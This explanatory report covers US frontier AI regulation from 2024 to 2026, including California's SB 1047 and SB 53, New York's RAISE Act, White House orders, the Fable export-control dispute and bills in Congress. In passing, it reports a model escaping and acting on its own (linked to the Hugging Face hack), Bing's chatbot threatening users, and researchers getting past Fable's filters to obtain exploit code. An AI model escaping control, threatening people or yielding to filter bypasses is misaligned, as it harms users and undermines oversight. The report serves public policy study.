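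Before release, the company had to test the model and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. From 2026 it also had to hire an independent auditor every year, and a senior executive had to sign a statement of compliance. The company had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as a model acting on its own in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. This applied even if nobody was hurt, so the company might well have had to report an escape like the one that led to the Hugging Face hack.

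The state's attorney general could sue over a violation that caused injury, damage or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for later violations. For a $100 million run, those maximums would be $10 million and $30 million. Courts could also award damages and order a company to change its conduct.

Much of this depended on "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases. A court would consider, among other things, how a company's protocol compared with those of companies with similar models. The standard could become stricter as the industry improved, without a new vote, but a company could not be sure in advance what a court would accept.

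### The veto

Bengio and Hinton supported the bill, as did Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. OpenAI, Meta, Google and many investors opposed it. So did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, who thought it would harm innovation, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). Wiener made large concessions in August, dropping a proposed regulatory division and criminal penalties for false statements. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but most opponents kept their position. The Assembly passed the bill by about three to one and the Senate by 30 to 9.

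Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that a threshold set by cost and computing power could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also wrote that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that any rule had to be based on "empirical evidence and science". But he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only law might be justified.

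Governor Newsom's objection to SB 1047's compute threshold is hard to reconcile with his signing SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 uses the same threshold and takes no more account of where a model is used. It differs mainly in its duties and liability, which the industry had fought hardest in SB 1047. Industry pressure therefore probably explains part of the change, though Newsom may also have learned something during the year that changed his view.

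### The expert group's sentence

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that leading AI experts would help the state develop rules, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version in June.

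The group took no position on any bill. Its most useful contribution was to define evidence more broadly than the bill's opponents had. Bommasani and colleagues argued that policymakers should consider simulations, adversarial tests and historical cases as well as harms that had already occurred. In two of the historical cases, cigarette makers and oil companies had known a good deal from their own research about the damage their products caused, while the public and legislators relied on what the companies chose to disclose. The group concluded that governments should use the industry's expertise but have independent ways to check its claims. It recommended public disclosure, whistleblower protection, outside evaluation, and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

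Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a much smaller bill, about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. He added the transparency duties in July, after the report came out. One of the report's eight principles is that policymakers can protect consumers, "leverage industry expertise, and recognize leading safety practices". The legislative findings in AGORA's copy of SB 53 repeat the whole sentence word for word, and the findings of New York's law, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), include a slightly shorter version.

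Study groups do not usually lead to laws like this one. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 states had set up AI committees and 18 had published reports, which generally gave more attention to AI's benefits than to its risks. Only three states have enacted statutes on frontier models. Besides its study group, California had a legislator with an unfinished bill and a governor who had publicly promised to act.

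### The two California bills compared

| Question | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing; operators of very large clusters | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Trigger | Start of training, release, each new year, an incident | Release, each quarter, an incident |
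| Duty | Take reasonable care, be able to shut the model down, do not release it at unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a safety framework, describe each new model, report incidents within 15 days |
| Checking | Annual outside audit; attorney general can see unredacted documents | State emergency office receives reports; no audit |
| Breach | Up to 10% of training cost, then 30%; damages | Up to $1 million per violation |
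| Legal authority | State law, unless federal law preempts it | The same |

SB 53 kept the expert group's proposals on disclosure, whistleblowers and incidents, but a company only has to describe how it uses outside evaluators and does not have to use any. The July version would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

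The large companies were already doing much of what SB 53 required. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that the major developers had voluntarily adopted and published safety frameworks, as many had promised to do at the Seoul summit. Most also published "system cards" with test results for new models, and SB 53 accepts a system card in place of a separate report.

The statute still placed new legal obligations on the companies. A large developer must now follow its own framework and publish any major change to it, with reasons, within 30 days. It can also be penalized for misleading statements about the framework. Every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. Voluntary reports had mostly covered models that companies were about to release, but the worst incidents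 of 2026 happened during testing and internal use.

### New York passes a stronger law, then replaces it

In June 2025 the New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. It revived several ideas Newsom had vetoed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, but only after legislators agreed to amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the technology industry had also pressed for changes.

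Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The law firm Cooley compares the two versions in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026):

| | Text signed in December 2025 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Release | Banned if it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
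| Outside audit | Every year | None |
| Whistleblowers | Special protection | None beyond existing law |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| State body in charge | Homeland security division | New office in the financial regulator |

New York's final law provides for stronger oversight than California's. Its new office can write regulations, including further reporting duties, while California's emergency office has no such general power. New York also requires large developers to register, disclose their main owners and pay a fee towards the office's costs. The fee partly solves the problem of funding inspectors, which California left to the state budget.

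The office made its first full-time hire in September 2026, as Spangler reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). In November the state's attorney general, Letitia James, set up a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, which is also the deadline for companies to register.

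### Washington tries to stop the states

State legislatures had become the main venue for AI rules, so companies that disliked those rules turned to Congress. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, supporters tied the ban to federal broadband money, so a state that regulated AI could lose funds. Governors and attorneys general from both parties objected, partly because the ban might have blocked laws protecting children and musicians. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

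That vote made opposition to the ban look stronger than it was. A compromise between the ban's main backer, Ted Cruz, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican critic, had collapsed the night before, and senators who had favoured the ban then voted to drop it because they had already lost.

On 11 December 2025 President Trump tried again, this time without Congress. He signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. The order also put some of the states' broadband money at risk. But a president cannot cancel a state statute by order. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and in March the law firm Cooley advised companies that it and SB 53 remained in force until Congress or a court acted. By then the White House was asking Congress for preemption.

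### Did the first bill cry wolf?

Some people who take AI risk seriously thought SB 1047 was a mistake. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argued that advocates had used the policy window opened by ChatGPT to regulate dangers that did not yet exist. In Leicht's account, they had to describe vivid disasters to win support for strict rules, and although organisations hedged their claims, officials remembered only the disasters. Leicht's main example is biological weapons, where some decision-makers came to see the danger as more urgent than the evidence supported. Advocates lost credibility when later studies suggested that current models gave limited help.

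A preventive rule also gives companies paperwork at once, while voters cannot see a catastrophe that did not happen. Leicht added that SB 1047 had created an organised opposition that would be quicker to assemble next time. On this view, advocates should have used their first opportunity to build government testing institutes, which make few enemies and gain credibility for later.

This argument explains some of what followed. The opponents did reassemble, and neither SB 53 nor the final RAISE Act requires audits or bans dangerous releases. But California enacted a law within ten months of Leicht's article, and New York and Illinois soon followed. SB 1047 seems unlikely to have exhausted the advocates' credibility in Sacramento, since the same legislator succeeded on the next attempt. The veto also led Newsom to promise an alternative, and that promise led to the expert group.

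Leicht conceded that the argument would be weaker if AI became dangerous in sudden jumps instead of gradually. The incidents of 2026 were somewhere in between. They alarmed officials but caused no mass harm, and advocates could point to existing statutes that needed strengthening.

### When asking for evidence becomes a way to wait

Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, arguing that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models caused mass casualties. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put a passage from Lofgren's letter beside a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress on tobacco and a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and invited readers to guess which was which. All three call for more evidence before any action.

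Their main argument, which does not depend on the comparison, is that a legislature that refuses to require disclosure until it has evidence may never get it, because companies hold much of the evidence about their own models and choose what to release. Microsoft, for instance, never published a report on what went wrong after its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it exploded on its tenth launch. They recommend that governments start with rules that produce information.

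A call for evidence is not wrong just because tobacco companies made such calls in bad faith. Lofgren was right that no AI model had caused mass casualties. Seventeen researchers, including Bommasani and Li, had asked for a high standard of evidence only before "highly committal" policy, which leaves room for disclosure rules. A premature ban on a type of model could be costly and hard to reverse, especially if legislators misunderstood the danger.

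Casper and colleagues also criticised that group for not disclosing that five of its members had ties to AI companies. Li, one of the five, later co-led California's expert group, and another, Percy Liang, advised it. Their participation is a fair reason to examine the report closely, but it rejected the view that a state must wait for observed harm and called for more mandatory disclosure from the industry.

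The two sides disagree less about SB 53 than about SB 1047. SB 53 requires developers to publish a framework, which is a small burden if the danger turns out to be small and gives legislators information if the danger is real. SB 1047 would have banned releases at "unreasonable risk". Someone would have had to judge that risk first, and in 2024 the science for doing so was immature.

### SB 53 in its first year

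SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the public still has little evidence about how well its incident reporting system works. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will not publish its first anonymized summary until 2027. Another department must also recommend that year whether to change the definition of a frontier model.

The Hugging Face hack exposed the most obvious gap in SB 53, and Pho reports that Wiener has called the law's failure to cover the hack a mistake. When the attorney general sued OpenAI in November, he relied on laws older and broader than SB 53. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he calls the company a "public nuisance" and wants it to give up profits from the practices at issue. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem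 every major laboratory had found. If the state wins, the payment could be far larger than SB 53's $1 million limit.

Singer and colleagues, in the Carnegie Endowment's report of November 2026, call the mix of company-written frameworks and official checks "trust but verify", a phrase from the 2025 expert report. The frameworks are largely in place. To strengthen the checks, they want California to build its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They regard SB 53 as a first step, written to produce evidence for stronger laws.

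The same small group of experts keeps supplying the details. Singer was a lead writer of both reports. Cuéllar co-led the first, worked on the second and is now at Anthropic. Another contributor to the second has joined the state office that receives the incident reports. A state with few specialists benefits from their experience, but it depends on people who move between government, research institutes and the companies it regulates.

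Some of the clauses that SB 1047's opponents defeated are under consideration again. By October 2026 California was again considering mandatory audits, as News From The States reported in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* (2026). On 18 November Newsom's office announced the next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). In New York, Hochul has suggested that the state could require an AI "kill switch", much like the shutdown clause in SB 1047.

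## The White House in 2026: from opposing regulation to controlling releases

In March 2026, California's law on frontier models was in force, New York's was a week from its final form, and the White House was asking Congress to override such laws. By the end of June, the administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back its newest ones. It did this without a new statute, while insisting that companies needed no permission to release a model.

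### One recommendation in March

President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws (Federal Register, 2025) singled out those that might violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to disclose information. Opponents of SB 53 could try to make the same argument against it. On 20 March 2026, the White House followed with proposals to Congress in its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

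The White House wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, which it considered an interstate matter that affects national security. It also wanted to bar states from penalising a developer when someone else used its model to break the law. States would keep their general laws on fraud, child protection and consumer protection. The White House did not want Congress to create any new federal body to write AI rules.

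The framework made one recommendation about frontier models, which was that Congress ensure national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand them and plan for any dangers, partly by consulting the developers. If Congress had enacted the framework as written, it would have removed the duties that states impose on frontier developers without replacing them with federal ones.

### Mythos and the cancelled signing

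In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company withheld it from the public. That ability can help defenders repair software or attackers break in. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos by early May, and the White House was considering an executive order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models. Some officials wanted the government to see models first but have no power to block them.

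Mythos was an unusual focusing event because it had harmed nobody. But Anthropic's warning was easier to act on than the open letters of 2023, because it concerned a specific ability of an existing model that government experts could test.

The White House also had an existing testing program to build on. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested models by agreement with developers, and in early May it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the planned order as largely an extension of that arrangement. Frazier and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, had earlier proposed a similar period for officials to "kick the tires" of a new model. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), dated 30 June, that it had worked with the government on the order's approach for ten weeks,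 which puts the start around 21 April.

The White House invited the heads of five AI companies to watch Trump sign the order on 21 May. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of them were already in flight. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning, and Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had also spoken to him. The critics feared that voluntary review would turn into licensing and help China catch up. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Trump told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects of it".

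The industry was divided over the order, and Semafor reported that OpenAI supported it. Trump's allies were also divided. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 others had asked the president to make testing mandatory, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted the order signed.

Trump signed the order on 2 June, twelve days late. The clearest change was a shorter government review, cut from 90 days to 30, as Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) notes. This reduced the testers' workload as well as the companies' delay. One critic had noted that companies recently released six models in three months. At that rate, a 90-day review would leave about six models under test at any time, and a 30-day review about two.

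### How Order 14409 works

The text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of it tells agencies to strengthen the government's own computer systems. The part on new models works in four steps:

1. The government develops a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model".
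2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They might be power companies or banks, which get time to repair their systems before attackers have similar tools.

The agencies had until 1 August to set this up. Under section 3(c), that part of the order may not be read as authorising a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit.

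A benchmark avoids the main weakness of the compute threshold in Biden's Order 14110 because it measures a dangerous ability directly and does not become outdated as algorithms improve. However, a developer cannot grade its own model on a secret test, whereas it can count the operations used to train the model. The public cannot check the test result either. The benchmark also covers only hacking, so a model that was good at designing biological weapons but bad at breaking into computers would not qualify.

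The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other gaps. The scheme will miss models if major developers decline to take part or if the review is too short to find the risks. The order provides no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically asked for any to run the software-flaw clearinghouse the order assigned to it.

Newsday reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, also welcomed it, but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

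### Fable is withdrawn and GPT-5.6 is delayed

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had filters to block dangerous hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable identify flaws in software despite the filters. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. On 12 June, after learning of the researchers' report, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including the company's own foreign employees, could use either model. The letter came ten days after an order that disclaimed any power to license AI models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

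The letter did not violate the order's wording. Section 3(c) limits only what officials may do under that section, and the Commerce Department used its separate power over exports.

The public evidence of danger was thin. Anthropic tested the reported technique and found that every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. The company had an interest in that result, but the government published no evidence against it. On the day of the letter, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence.

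The dispute ended in a bargain. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The Commerce Department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models. He added that the department could reimpose the restrictions. Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after its withdrawal.

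While Fable was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next release, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and opened a preview for a small group on 26 June, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

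CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI released it to everyone on 9 July. A source told Axios that the government had approved the release. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

### A framework nobody outside could read

Officials finished the voluntary testing framework in early August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News. A month later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to the text, or whether a company that joined could still share its models with foreign governments. Industry sources had asked that last question about the draft order in May. The answer matters to Britain because its AI Security Institute can test models only if developers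 let it.

The government could reasonably keep the test itself secret, because published hacking tasks would show other governments what worries the NSA, and developers could train their models to pass or fail them. Those reasons do not apply to the procedure, which includes how long officials have to answer, who chooses the trusted partners and how a company can object. Publishing only the procedure would let other companies and foreign governments plan around it.

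### The September accord

On 29 September Trump met Musk of SpaceX, Zuckerberg of Meta, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*. Their six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft and Amazon, which had made promises to the White House in July 2023, were not among the six.

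Trump also signed a separate document that day, an executive order that made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, as Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, now chairs.

The accord had no dates until the task force met the companies on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company agreed to do:

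| By the end of | Each company's promises |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up a staff team to watch over the safety of its models; engage an outside auditor; say which technical safety controls it plans and when they will be ready |
| January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls; try to convene independent directors to check that it is keeping to the accord |

These dates make the accord much easier to check than the promises of 2023, which had none. An outsider will be able to see on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and companies must hire them a month before the deadline for the standards they would presumably check, which each company writes for itself. No one has fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls are supposed to monitor, according to IT之家, a Chinese technology site summarising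 Semafor's report.

The accord's terms resemble those of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The act requires listed companies to have internal controls, outside auditors and independent audit committees. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces that law. The resemblance doesn't show who proposed the accord's terms, and Trump announced Clayton's role only after the companies had signed. If the terms did come from financial regulation, they omit its most important parts: a common accounting standard, a regulator that inspects the auditors, and penalties.

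### Licensing without a law?

The administration used three different instruments in 2026:

| Question | Order 14409 | Letter to Anthropic | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developers that choose to take part | Anthropic, for two models | The six companies that signed |
| Trigger | A classified result for hacking ability | Access by any foreign person | Calendar dates |
| Duty | None; a developer may offer early access | Get a licence first | Hire an auditor, set standards, review compliance |
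| Checking | Government testers | Commerce Department | Auditors and a board committee |
| Breach | No penalty | Export-control penalties | No penalty |
| Legal authority | No power to compel | Export control law, in dispute | None |

Critics argue that these pieces, together with the GPT-5.6 request, add up to a licensing system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case. It points out that the government now influences which standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it, all without a statute, published criteria or a clear way to challenge decisions in court. In its most striking hypothetical, officials could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. The fear of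 favouritism has some basis, because the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" only months before the Commerce Department acted against the company's models.

The think tank accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model quickly, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic similarly supports a government power to block unsafe releases, but under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear".

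The administration defends its approach by saying that nothing is compulsory. Others defend it because it is quick and can change with the technology. The Commerce Department acted three days after Fable's release, and the NSA can adjust its threshold without a vote. Frazier and Rozenshtein, writing before the letter to Anthropic, conceded that a secret benchmark would let officials favour some companies over others and that a voluntary scheme might later become mandatory. They thought the cyber threat justified these risks, and warned that without a settled process the government would overreach in the next emergency. They still wanted Congress to write the long-term rules.

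The two defences are hard to combine. If a company can safely ignore a request, the government has no quick way to stop a dangerous release, but if companies comply because they expect an export-control letter, the request is not really voluntary. OpenAI's case does not show which is true. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI called its limit voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's, but it accepted the limit two weeks after Anthropic had lost access to its own market. OpenAI may have feared the same treatment or wanted a good relationship with the officials writing the framework.

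"Licensing" is too generous a word in one way, because an ordinary licensing agency tells applicants what they must show, gives reasons for a refusal and allows an appeal. The need for speed cannot justify leaving out all three, since a government can act first and publish its reasons a week later.

### Is a chatbot's answer an export?

The letter to Anthropic is the only one of the three instruments that compelled anyone, and its legal basis is doubtful. The Commerce Department cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and a regulation on military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown examines both in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It finds three novelties:

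- **The model.** The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology.
- **The access.** In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had held that using software remotely is not an export. A bill in Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that legislators think it lacks that power now.
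- **The reach.** The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign person in the world.

The department's best reply is that access gradually gives away the technology through distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a rival on the answers. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by analogy that programmers can laboriously reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the export rules do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as releasing its source code. The essay finds other possible powers even weaker. Sanctions law, for instance, exempts "informational materials". In May 2025, the Trump administration dropped a Biden-era rule that would have created a control category for model weights.

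A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the letter. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later, and courts are often reluctant to rule on restrictions that have ended. But Lutnick's warning that he could reimpose them gives the customer an argument for continuing the case. Until a court decides, other developers won't know whether the department could do the same to them.

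### What the incidents caused

Most of the steps in Washington's change of policy came before the Hugging Face break-in of July, so the break-in did not start it. Trump signed the order on 2 June, the letter to Anthropic followed on 12 June, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 on 26 June. The order also set the 1 August deadline for the testing framework, and OpenAI disclosed the break-in only days before that date. Officials may have changed some of the framework's wording because of the break-in, but outsiders cannot tell while the text is secret.

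The Mythos alarm explains the order much better. An administration that had spent a year removing AI rules began drafting the order within weeks of Anthropic's announcement. Since GPT-5.5 soon had similar abilities, another model would probably have caused the same alarm a little later. However, the alarm was not enough to get the order signed on 21 May, and the order's content came mostly from testing agreements that predated Mythos.

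The letter to Anthropic has the clearest single trigger, Amazon's report, but that report explains the timing of the response better than its form. Officials could have asked Anthropic to fix the filter, which it eventually did.

The July break-in is more likely to have influenced the September accord than any other step. The accord deals with what happens inside the company, where the break-in began, whereas the June order concerned what outsiders might do with a model after its release. More incidents had followed the break-in, and by September CBS News was calling one at Anthropic "the fourth of its kind". But the midterm elections were also five weeks away, and hostility to AI was growing among Trump's supporters. The companies had been cooperating since the spring, partly to avoid something stricter. The accord would therefore have suited both Trump and the companies even without a break-in.

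Baumgartner and Jones's theory explains the kind of rules that resulted well. Once the White House saw AI as a security problem as well as a source of growth, new offices took it up, and each used the tools it already had. The NSA got a classified test of models' hacking ability, and the Commerce Department used an export licence. No comparable federal measure covered biological weapons or models that resist human control. The accord could cover those dangers, depending on how the companies and the task force define "critical areas".

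## Bills in Congress in 2026: when general concern became legal text

While the White House relied on voluntary tests and a disputed export-control letter, members of Congress were drafting legislation. Their main proposal in June 2026 would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. By early December they had three stronger proposals, none of which Congress has enacted. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in force.

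### The June draft

On 4 June, days after President Trump signed his order on voluntary testing, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a discussion draft, which members circulate for comment before they introduce a bill. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft was 269 pages long and also covered jobs and sharing information about cyber threats.

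The draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from models they used only internally. It defined that risk with the same figures as California's SB 53, more than 50 people killed or injured or more than $1 billion in property damage. The penalty was much heavier, at up to $1 million a day. A 30-day violation could cost $30 million, while SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation.

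The draft also went further than SB 53 on verification. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office includes "independent verification organizations" among its defined terms. These private auditors would need a licence from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body.

In exchange, states would have been barred for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, though they could still have regulated how people use AI. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Large developers would have kept duties much like those in SB 53, but no state could have tightened them during those three years.

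Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called this preemption clause a "generational mistake", and ARI ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Charlie Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought the preemption clause made it harmful on balance.

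### Seven weeks of revision

The sponsors introduced a much narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The new bill limited preemption to three specific functions and gave the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It also replaced the single revenue test with levels of coverage:

| Developer | Main duties |
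|---|---|
| Any that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| "Large": $50 million in revenue and $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Also publish a safety framework, register and have an annual independent audit |
| "Very large" | Also have a licensed verifier judge whether the framework is adequate |

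The July bill's spending test would cover companies that the June draft left out. A start-up with $60 million in revenue that had spent $1.2 billion on AI development would not have been subject to the June draft's main duties, but it would count as large under the July bill.

The bill also had a firmer legal basis than anything the White House had used. The long title of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* refers to AI "in interstate and foreign commerce", which the Constitution lets Congress regulate. Congress would not have to rely on a broad reading of a Korean War statute or classify a chatbot's answers as exports.

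In a statement on Capitol Releases, Trahan credited critics' comments on the June draft with much of the bill's improvement. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on auditing AI companies, had worried about the draft but praised the bill's narrower preemption and stronger audits, according to another statement on the site.

Under the bill, a licensed private body would decide whether a very large developer's framework was adequate. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, liked this because Congress would not have to write detailed technical standards into law. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that licensing might draw money and talent to independent testing. Nobody yet knows how much testing is enough to call a system safe, and the best independent testers are a few small organisations that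 depend on whatever access they can negotiate. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, says the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work failed in practice.

A verifier that competes for customers also has a reason to be lenient, however, and the government might discover that only after an accident.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act on the day the FRONTIER Act was introduced. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, links the bill to the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in may explain the timing, but the idea was older, since California's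 SB 1047 had included a shutdown requirement in 2024.

Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. On 16 September, the House passed a bill directing state regulators to consider charging data centres the full cost of the new power they need, so members evidently had time for a bill about AI's effect on electricity prices, which voters notice every month.

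### Senators agree on a goal but publish no text

The Senate negotiators (Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and senior Democrat Amy Klobuchar) had unusual power to pass a bill. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill within a week.

Four days later there was still no public text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises the terms Reuters had obtained. AI companies would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

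The negotiators had not settled who would run the safety tests, what would happen after a failure, or how much power the government should have. The first two are among the hardest questions in any rule. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

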